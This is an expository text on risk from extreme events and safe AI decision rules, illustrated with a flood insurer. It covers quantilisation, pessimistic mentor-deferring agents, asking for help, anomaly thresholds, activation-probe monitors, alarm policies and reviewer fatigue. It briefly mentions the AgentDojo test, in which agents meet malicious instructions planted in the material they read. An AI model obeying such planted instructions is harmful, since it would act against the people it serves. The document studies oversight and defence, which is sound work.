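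The practical effect depends heavily on the number of records, n. If the recorded logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the contribution of very large losses to the mean falls as the loss grows to eⁿ times the median, then rises. With 1,000 records, it starts to rise at about 10^434 times the median, which no flood could reach. With five records, it starts to rise at only 148 times the median. The next table gives the mean loss, in multiples of the median, when a single loss can't exceed a cap.

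| Cap, in multiples of the median | Mean with 5 records | Mean with 1,000 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1.65 |
| 1 million | 32 | 1.65 |

If there are 1,000 records and the bell curve is correct, any realistic cap gives the same answer, but with only five records the answer depends largely on the cap.

Weitzman was concerned with climate change, where losses reduce what whole societies can consume. Risk aversion makes the problem worse because, at a plausible degree of it, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level. When the scale is uncertain, the expected value of one sure extra unit in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up any amount of consumption to provide that unit.

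### Ways to remove the infinity

One reply is that no outcome is infinitely bad. Weitzman's model includes a floor on consumption, below which things can't get worse. The floor depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end, by analogy with the value that economists put on a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If the value is 1,000 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit there is worth about a million times as much. Even if lowering the floor cuts the chance of reaching it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000, that outcome's contribution to the expectation rises from 0.1 to 2.

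Under Weitzman's *dismal theorem*, the expectation grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows, no matter how many observations there are. For any fixed floor, though, the expectation approaches its true value as observations accumulate.

Another reply sets an upper limit on the losses themselves, for instance the total value of property on the flood plain. Weitzman accepts this where people have strong prior knowledge of the maximum damage, or where the risk affects only a small part of a society's assets. A single flood plain probably qualifies, but Weitzman argues that climate change does not.

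The remaining option is to reject the heavy tail, either by cutting it off or by assuming from the start that very large scales are extremely improbable. Weitzman objects that the answer then depends on a cut-off that nobody can justify from data. Pindyck (2012), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, adds that nobody knows the probability distributions for future temperatures and their impacts, which makes cost–benefit analysis based on expected values very difficult.

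These replies remove the infinity and weaken the claim that a heavy tail must dominate the decision. Once there is a worst outcome, a thin-tailed distribution with a 1% chance of reaching it is worse in that respect than a heavy-tailed one with a 0.1% chance. But Weitzman is right that a bound can decide the result. The planner's layout A had a lower expected loss than layout B because B had a 1% chance of costing 2 billion. If losses were capped at 1 billion, B would have the lower expected loss. The insurer can repeat the comparison with several plausible caps. If the preferred layout changes, the insurer needs an engineer's estimate of the maximum damage more than a better curve.

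### The chance that the model is wrong

A model can also report a catastrophe probability so small that it seems safe to ignore. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

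The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. With an exponential tail, the insurer's chance of a loss above 200 million was 1 in 120 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the tail really has γ = 0.5, which gives 1 in 3,000, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 300,000. If the original estimate used γ = 0.3 instead, the same 1% doubt raises the chance only from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 17,000.

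Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. They recommend judging the theory, the model and the calculations separately. If these have a 0.1%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being inadequate, the whole argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed.

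*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so the figure mostly shows that the danger is negligible if the physics is right.

Extra uncertainty can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also argue that safety arguments are still useful even though any of them may be flawed, because adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to two flood models fitted to the same 1,000 losses, because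 the shared data means they aren't independent.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and is usually a guess. If the reader in the example changes that guess from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion. The formula is useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

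Acting on such guesses can also lead to paralysis. If tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed disaster could rule out almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, and replies that for AI the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help with risks whose probabilities really are tiny. But the paper also points out that doing nothing is often just one more option, so an insurer that worries about unknown flaws in a new embankment should also worry about unknown flaws in the old one.

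*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes. A system can stay safe by never acting, which makes its predictions useless, or it can maximise expected utility and accept a significant chance of a bad outcome. Quantilisation, pessimism and asking for help lie between these extremes and rely on a trusted person or policy, so nobody has to calculate the probability of an unprecedented loss.

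### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised the work in *New paper* (2015). A quantilising system starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the layouts that experienced engineers tend to propose. It ranks the actions by predicted utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Let p(a) be the probability that the engineers propose layout a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q raises the probability of each layout in it by a factor of 1/q and sets the others to zero. (A layout on the boundary may get something in between.) Hence Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every layout. If c(a) is any hidden cost that is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all layouts gives

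expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p

The derivation doesn't require anyone to know the costs, and it allows them to be arbitrarily large.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' layouts has a hidden flaw that costs 1 billion, so the average hidden cost is 100,000 per layout. If the flawed layouts have the highest predicted savings, a program that always picks the top layout loses 1 billion every time. With q = 0.01, at most one pick in 100 is flawed, so the expected hidden cost is at most 10 million. The next table assumes that predicted savings are normally distributed.

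| q | Average predicted saving, in standard deviations above the engineers' average | Limit on expected hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100 million |

The limit grows tenfold with each step, while the savings grow more and more slowly. If a standard deviation is worth 3 million, q = 0.1 has the best guaranteed result of the four, a gain of about 4.3 million.

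No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher average predicted utility than quantilization. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a rule makes some action much more likely than the trusted policy does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action. Every rule with the 1/q guarantee must therefore keep Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, where Q(a) is the rule's probability of choosing action a and p(a) is the trusted policy's. Average predicted utility is highest when the rule gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q.

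The guarantee can still be worthless. If the trusted policy's own expected cost is infinite, so is the limit. If the insurer needs a layout that engineers would propose once in 10 million tries, q has to be about 1 in 10 million, and the limit in the example becomes 1 trillion. The guarantee also limits only the average cost, so with q = 0.01 the insurer could still face a 1% chance of a flaw that bankrupts it.

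Repeated decisions are another weakness, as MIRI acknowledges. If the system quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular combination of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted policy. If costs add up across decisions, the total is still at most ten times the trusted policy's total. The problem arises when harm depends on the combination, for example if each new house is harmless but a hundred of them together block the river's overflow channel. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs in different steps are independent.

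*When to use quantilization* also considers hidden effects that are good. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, choosing the best-looking action may have the better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation of the engineers keeps a guarantee, because their hidden gains may offset their hidden losses and a quantiliser could discard the gains. Quantilisation therefore best suits tasks where an action can be far worse than it looks but not far better, and where doing moderately better than a person is enough. The essay leaves open whether important real tasks meet these conditions.

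### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them as it observes more. Before each action, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models.

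Suppose the insurer has three models and two layouts, with values between 0 and 1:

| Model | Probability | Value of layout A | Value of layout B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floods stay as they are | 90% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Floods get worse | 7% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A dam may fail | 3% | 0.1 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers the top two models. The worst value is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so it chooses B. With β = 0.98, it also considers the dam failure and chooses A, whose worst value is 0.1.

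An agent that always assumes the worst would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can choose an action when the agent defers. The agent also learns a set of models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it calculates three numbers:

- X is the value of following the mentor, according to one world model and one mentor model drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs.
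- Y is the value of the agent's own best plan under the worst plausible model.
- Z is a random positive number, for example between 0 and 2.

The agent defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. With β = 0.95 in the example, Y is 0.5. If X comes out at 0.9, the agent defers when Z is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. The randomness ensures that the agent keeps consulting the mentor occasionally for as long as the mentor might do better.

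Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the action worth 1.

Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before. For each such event, imagine a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Past data can't count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the true one. While it remains among the plausible models, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

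1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to this model. Nobody has to describe the event or even recognise it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, so the agent must take seriously almost every model it can't rule out. The same argument applies to unprecedented good events, since the agent can't know that they are good. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

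The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the set must contain the true model. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that is. Like the replies to Weitzman that bound utility, the theory rules out infinite losses by assumption, because it restricts rewards to between 0 and 1.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards, yet most learning theory assumes that a system can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. No method can reliably choose the right one without outside information, but a system that can ask a mentor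 doesn't have to find out by trying one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that makes T decisions and must avoid an irreparable mistake in all of them. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each decision. Standard theory asks only for the average error per decision to approach zero as T grows, which is far too weak here:

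| Risk per decision | Survival over 10,000 decisions | Survival over 1 million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√T | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/(T√T) | 99% | 99.9% |

The risk per decision approaches zero in every row, but only in the last does the total risk approach zero as well.

The method learns to predict the mentor's choices and asks the mentor about a small random share of decisions to improve its predictions. Before acting on a prediction, it checks for a past situation within distance ε of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks for help.

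This works under three main assumptions. The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The system can measure the distance between situations. Finally, an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If two situations are a distance d apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.

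A wrong prediction then adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions. With one input, the settings in the 2025 paper make ε equal to 1/√T and the number of wrong predictions roughly the fourth root of T. If L is 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, 100 million decisions lead to about 100 wrong predictions, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The total added risk is then at most about 1%, and the system asks for help in about 1% of decisions.

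Plaut and colleagues prove that without learnability, any method that asks for help in a vanishing share of decisions can end in almost certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, the correct action in one group provides no information about the others, and the system has asked about only a few groups. Over a million decisions, it will guess wrong about half a million times. If each wrong guess adds an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

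The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. If each of T decisions earns at most 1, a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most about T, even if it ruins every later decision. Multiplying T by the total added risk therefore gives a rough limit on the reward lost compared with the mentor. Because the total added risk approaches zero, the average loss per decision does too.

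The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made every decision, so the agent's past damage counts against it. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's comparison for performance, in which the mentor takes over from the agent's current situation. Under their comparison, an agent that has already done irreparable damage can still match the mentor, so their safety result has to cover that damage separately.

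The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs n grows. The limit on the share of decisions that need help falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Inputs | Share needing help over 1 million decisions | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, so a real system may need much less help. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could improve the limits a lot, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

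### What caution requires and what it costs

All three rules are only as safe as the person or policy they rely on. If the insurer's engineer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a ruinous mistake in each decision, the chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 decisions is 63%. A system that adds only 1% to that risk is still dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. However, Cohen and Hutter's rule requires only that the mentor's own choices don't cause the catastrophe, which is easier than spotting a dangerous plan made by someone else.

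Asking for help also requires a good measure of similarity. Suppose a dam holds at 299 millimetres of rain and fails at 301. The two storms have almost identical rainfall, but an action that is safe in one could be disastrous in the other. Plaut and colleagues rightly reply that a good description of the situation would place such cases far apart, but the insurer would need to know about the dam to build such a description. Their analysis also assumes that the system measures distances perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Quantilisation needs no such measure, and the pessimistic agent relies instead on a set of models that must include the true one.

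Caution also means giving up some gains. If engineers have only ever made alloys with up to 4% of an additive, a model following any of the three rules is unlikely to find the stronger alloy at 5% unless the trusted policy or the mentor tries it first. The loss is small for an alloy, but it can be much larger if the current situation is itself dangerous. Suppose a town's old embankment has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing a 2 billion loss. If the insurer waits five years for an engineer to approve a new design, it accepts about a 5% chance of that loss.

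## Flagging unfamiliar and high-stakes cases for human review

In the theory of asking for help, a system refers a case to a mentor if it is unlike earlier ones. In practice, a system has two reasons to *flag* a case, which means signaling that a person or a stronger checker should review it before the system acts. The case may be unfamiliar, or a mistake may have very serious consequences, and either can be true without the other.

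Suppose the insurer's records contain only buildings, and someone claims for a flooded houseboat worth 20,000. The claim is unfamiliar, but even a completely wrong estimate would do little damage. A claim for a flooded hospital worth 60 million may closely resemble several earlier hospital claims, yet a 10% error would cost 6 million. In some data, most unusual events are harmless. In one of the two European Space Agency missions analysed in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026), experts had marked 613 rare but normal events and only 31 anomalies.

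The insurer would miss the hospital if it flagged only cases that were both unfamiliar and costly. Flagging cases that meet either condition produces more false alarms, because two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary cases together send up to 2% of them to review.

The predictor's own loss estimate can't replace these signals. A random forest can't predict a loss above the 80 million record, and a neural network may predict something closer to the average, so the estimate may be low in the cases that most need review. Checking whether several models disagree can also miss these cases, as it can with reward models. The insurer's contracts give a better measure of the stakes, because they state the most it could have to pay for each property, regardless of what the predictor estimates.

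### Distance from the training data

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes two common scores for unfamiliarity. One is the distance from a new case to its k-th nearest training example. With k = 5, a flood gets a low score if at least five past floods closely resemble it. The other is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case is from the centre of the data and allows for how the inputs vary together:

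distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of inputs, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Suppose rainfall and river level have a correlation of 0.9. A flood with both inputs 2 standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. A flood with rainfall 2 standard deviations above average and river level 2 below has a distance of 8.9, although each input is as far from its average as in the first flood.

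With images or text, developers usually compute distances from a network's internal signals instead of the raw inputs, which can hide what is unusual about a case. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that if training has nearly eliminated the signals that would set unfamiliar cases apart, every distance score based on the remaining signals fails. For example, a network trained only on river floods may learn to ignore how salty the water is. None of these scores would then flag a flood from the sea as unfamiliar, even though salt water does more damage to wiring.

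The cut-off must also depend on the number of inputs. If d inputs follow a bell curve, a typical case lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 64 inputs that distance is 8, so the usual limit of 3 would flag almost every case. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) found that this limit became useless on datasets with 36 and 64 inputs, and replaced it with the distance that 99% of ordinary cases should stay within, about 4.1 for 6 inputs and 9.7 for 64.

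Some cases are unusually large but follow a familiar pattern. Engelke and colleagues describe scores that treat size and direction separately, where direction for a storm would be how the rain is spread across the gauges. If past large storms always covered the whole catchment, an even larger storm that also covers it is less suspicious than an equally large reading at a single gauge, which may be broken.

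### Setting the threshold with a tail fit

Asadi's limit assumes that ordinary cases follow a bell curve. A tail fit avoids this assumption by using the highest scores in the data to estimate how often ordinary cases score very high. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the unfamiliarity scores above a preliminary threshold, as the insurer did with losses. The scores come from ordinary cases, preferably ones the model did not train on. The extreme-quantile formula then gives the alarm threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

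Suppose the insurer has 10,000 scores, 2% of them are above a preliminary threshold of 4, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is then 5.7 for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 9.7 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. The insurer couldn't find the second threshold by counting, because 10,000 scores are too few to locate a level that only one score in 100,000 exceeds.

Asadi tested such thresholds on seven datasets. The score came from a mixture of bell curves fitted to normal data, and it was high wherever this mixture gave a case a low probability density. Five of the datasets show the pattern:

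| Dataset | Inputs | False alarms, target 1% | False alarms, target 0.1% | Anomalies detected, target 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

The false-alarm rates were fairly close to the targets for up to 16 inputs. With 64 inputs, they were 4 and 12 times too high. A detector can also have an accurate false-alarm rate and still miss most anomalies. On Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, the false-alarm rate nearly matched the 1% target, but the detector found only 19% of the anomalies at that threshold.

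Alcarria and colleagues retrained their detectors every month and set the threshold from the top 2% of scores, with a target of 1%. For the first mission, the score combined the distance to the nearest of several centres with a measure of how sparse the data were around each point. For the second, the score was a neural network's error in reproducing the data. The system detected 41% of events in the first mission and 62% in the second.

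It also flagged 2.3% of normal data points in the first mission and 19.9% in the second. The researchers say 1% was a target, not a guarantee. The threshold's slow adjustment may explain part of the excess. Each month the threshold moved only 5% of the way to its newly calculated value, so after a lasting change in the data it would cover less than half the distance in a year. The system also merged alarms less than six hours apart, which may have marked the normal data between them as anomalous.

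Neither study tested false-alarm targets too low to estimate by counting, which is where a tail fit would be most useful.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes an alternative that guarantees a limit on false alarms. The insurer computes a *p-value* for each new case, which is roughly the share of ordinary cases with a score at least as high. If it flags every case with a p-value of 1% or less, an ordinary case has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, whichever scoring method it uses. The guarantee requires exchangeability, so it would not have held after a lasting change in the spacecraft data. As with conformal intervals, very low error rates require very many past cases.

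### Reading the stakes from a model's activations

The insurer can look up the value of each property in its contracts, but it has to estimate the stakes of a conversation with its chatbot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated the stakes of conversations with *probes*, small classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They counted a conversation as high-stakes if the model's response could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice.

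GPT-4o, a language model, generated the training data. It invented high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7. They also removed messages whose stakes a simple word-counting classifier could identify, so that the probe would have to learn more than vocabulary.

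The main probe uses activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. For each token, it computes how strongly the token suggests high stakes and how much weight to give it. It then converts the weighted average into a probability.

The researchers tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random low-stakes one, which is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. The best probes averaged above 0.91, similar to separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation those monitors did, because they used activations that had already been computed.

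These results probably somewhat overstate performance on real conversations. The researchers again left out ambiguous cases, and GPT-4o labelled the test data too, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. The probes also reacted to some individual words. One harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors counted as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

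At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a lower threshold, followed by a check that takes more compute. In one of their two-stage systems, the probe scored every conversation and a language model checked only the 40% with the least certain scores, which was as accurate as having the language model check them all. As few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting also improved the probes noticeably.

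### From scores to alarms

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms, so a probe with a high AUROC may still work poorly as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) re-examined the data from McKenzie and colleagues with a monitor that combined activations and text. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected 64% of high-stakes inputs when the threshold was chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%.

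The developer also needs enough safe cases to choose the threshold. The most cautious choice for limiting false alarms is the highest score among m safe cases. This threshold allows more than 5% false alarms only if all m scores fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the developer needs 59 safe cases. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases.

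One of Gao's four tests, on agents using a business website, had only 23 independent safe cases. That was too few for any threshold to meet even the 10% false-alarm limit with the required confidence, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Having enough cases doesn't help if conditions change. Another test used AgentDojo, in which agents encounter malicious instructions in the material they read. A threshold based on 100 safe cases should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the rate was 18.7%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, an excess this large would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring. A different version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

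False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after ten checks and a 64% chance after twenty. The insurer should therefore set its false-alarm limit per claim, since a reviewer has to open the whole claim whichever step caused the alarm.

### Checking before irreversible actions

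If a system acts on its own, the developer can also judge the stakes by whether its next action can be undone. The insurer could let an agent read files and draft letters, but require approval before it sends a letter, pays a claim or cancels a policy. This rule doesn't depend on a severity estimate, so it still works when the predicted loss is far too low.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a rule of this kind with language models as supervisors. In a simulated online shop, an agent handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The supervisor saw the work so far before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished. It could replace one action per task with another.

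A task contained an average of 17 such actions, so a reversibility rule alone doesn't make checks rare. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 58% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm. The insurer could lower this rate with a fixed exemption for small payments, but an agent might then make thousands of small wrong payments.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. An insurer can correct a flood-risk rating in its database at any time, but the correction won't undo the sale of 10,000 policies at the wrong price. Waiting for review can also cause irreversible harm. If a system holds back an evacuation warning for an hour until someone approves it, people may lose the hour they needed to leave.

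### A hundred true cases in a million

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 cases in a million need a person's attention, and a detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 cases correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so a reviewer sees about 105 false alarms for every true case.

Tests often hide this problem because they use equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did. With 43% detection and 1% false alarms, about 98% of the flags in such a test are correct. At the same rates, only 0.4% of the flags among the insurer's million cases would be correct.

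A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a stronger model examines the 10,094 flagged cases, keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the others. The reviewer then gets about 86 true cases and 100 false alarms, but the system misses 14 of the 100 true cases instead of 5. If both checks are triggered by the word "emergency", the second one removes far fewer false alarms.

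Review can be worth the money even when few flags are true. If each true case would cost 1 million and reviewers prevent half of those losses, checking all 10,094 flags saves an average of about 4,700 per flag. But at ten minutes each, the flags take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. If all million cases arrive in a single day, the insurer needs around 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to check the flags without a queue. If there is a queue, the insurer can put the cases with the highest insured values first, but it must still decide what the system does with the others while they wait.

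### What reviewers can and can't catch

These calculations assume that a reviewer pays as much attention to the ten-thousandth flag as to the first. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research that this is unrealistic. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop *approval fatigue* and stop looking closely at what they approve. They are also prone to *automation bias*, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

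Reviewers also often lack context. An agent may produce plans, search results and messages faster than anyone can read them, and the reviewer may see only the last step. A payment of 40,000 can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the agent has already paid the same claim.

The problem may get worse as systems improve. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the cases where they are most needed. An adjuster who has spent five years approving a model's estimates may no longer be able to estimate the losses from an unprecedented flood.

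Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, preserving their skills and slowing them down at important moments. They also cite evidence that people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before making their own. The insurer could therefore ask adjusters for an estimate before showing them the model's. It could also add old cases with known answers to the queue to measure how many its reviewers miss. Measuring this without the added cases would take a long time, because only 95 of the 10,000 flags are true cases.

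### Interventions that break good work

A reviewer can also do harm by interfering with work that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this with a language model as the reviewer, which they call a critic. If it predicted that an agent was going to fail, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent. The critic's predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but the interventions often did more harm than good. The last column gives the best result from four versions of the method:

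| Task | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Answering questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Answering questions | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures it turns into successes, and d the share of successes it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

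p · r − (1 − p) · d

so the critic helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with the household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so at least 82% of tasks had to be failing already. About 89% were, and the critic did help. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot with 50 tasks before using a critic. That is a cheap precaution, but if an agent succeeds only 11% of the time, one pass through 50 tasks gives five or six successes from which to estimate d.

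The same formula applies to the insurer's reviewers. Of the flagged cases, 95 are real and 9,999 are harmless. If reviewers correct 90% of the real ones, they introduce more errors than they fix once they wrongly block more than about 0.9% of the harmless ones. This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally serious. If missing a real case is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a harmless one, review is worthwhile even if the reviewers block every flagged case.

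Canale and Soulis found much less disruption. Each of their five supervisors intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 tasks that were going to succeed, and this hardly changed the success rate. In the 62 tasks that were going to fail, interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. The supervisors replaced a particular action with a specific alternative, which probably disturbs an agent less than a general warning or a second attempt. But 71% of the tasks were going to fail, and Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agents rarely corrected on their own. The results are therefore weak evidence about supervising a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks.

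A model that can explain a failure afterwards may still be unable to prevent it. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete failed task and knew that the task had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, compared with only 31 when it supervised the same tasks live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards.

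For reversible work, the insurer can avoid most of this disruption by reviewing the result after the agent finishes. Vasudev and colleagues likewise suggest choosing among completed attempts when interruptions do more harm than good. A reviewer still needs to check payments and policy cancellations before they go through, and should see the whole file, not just the proposed action.
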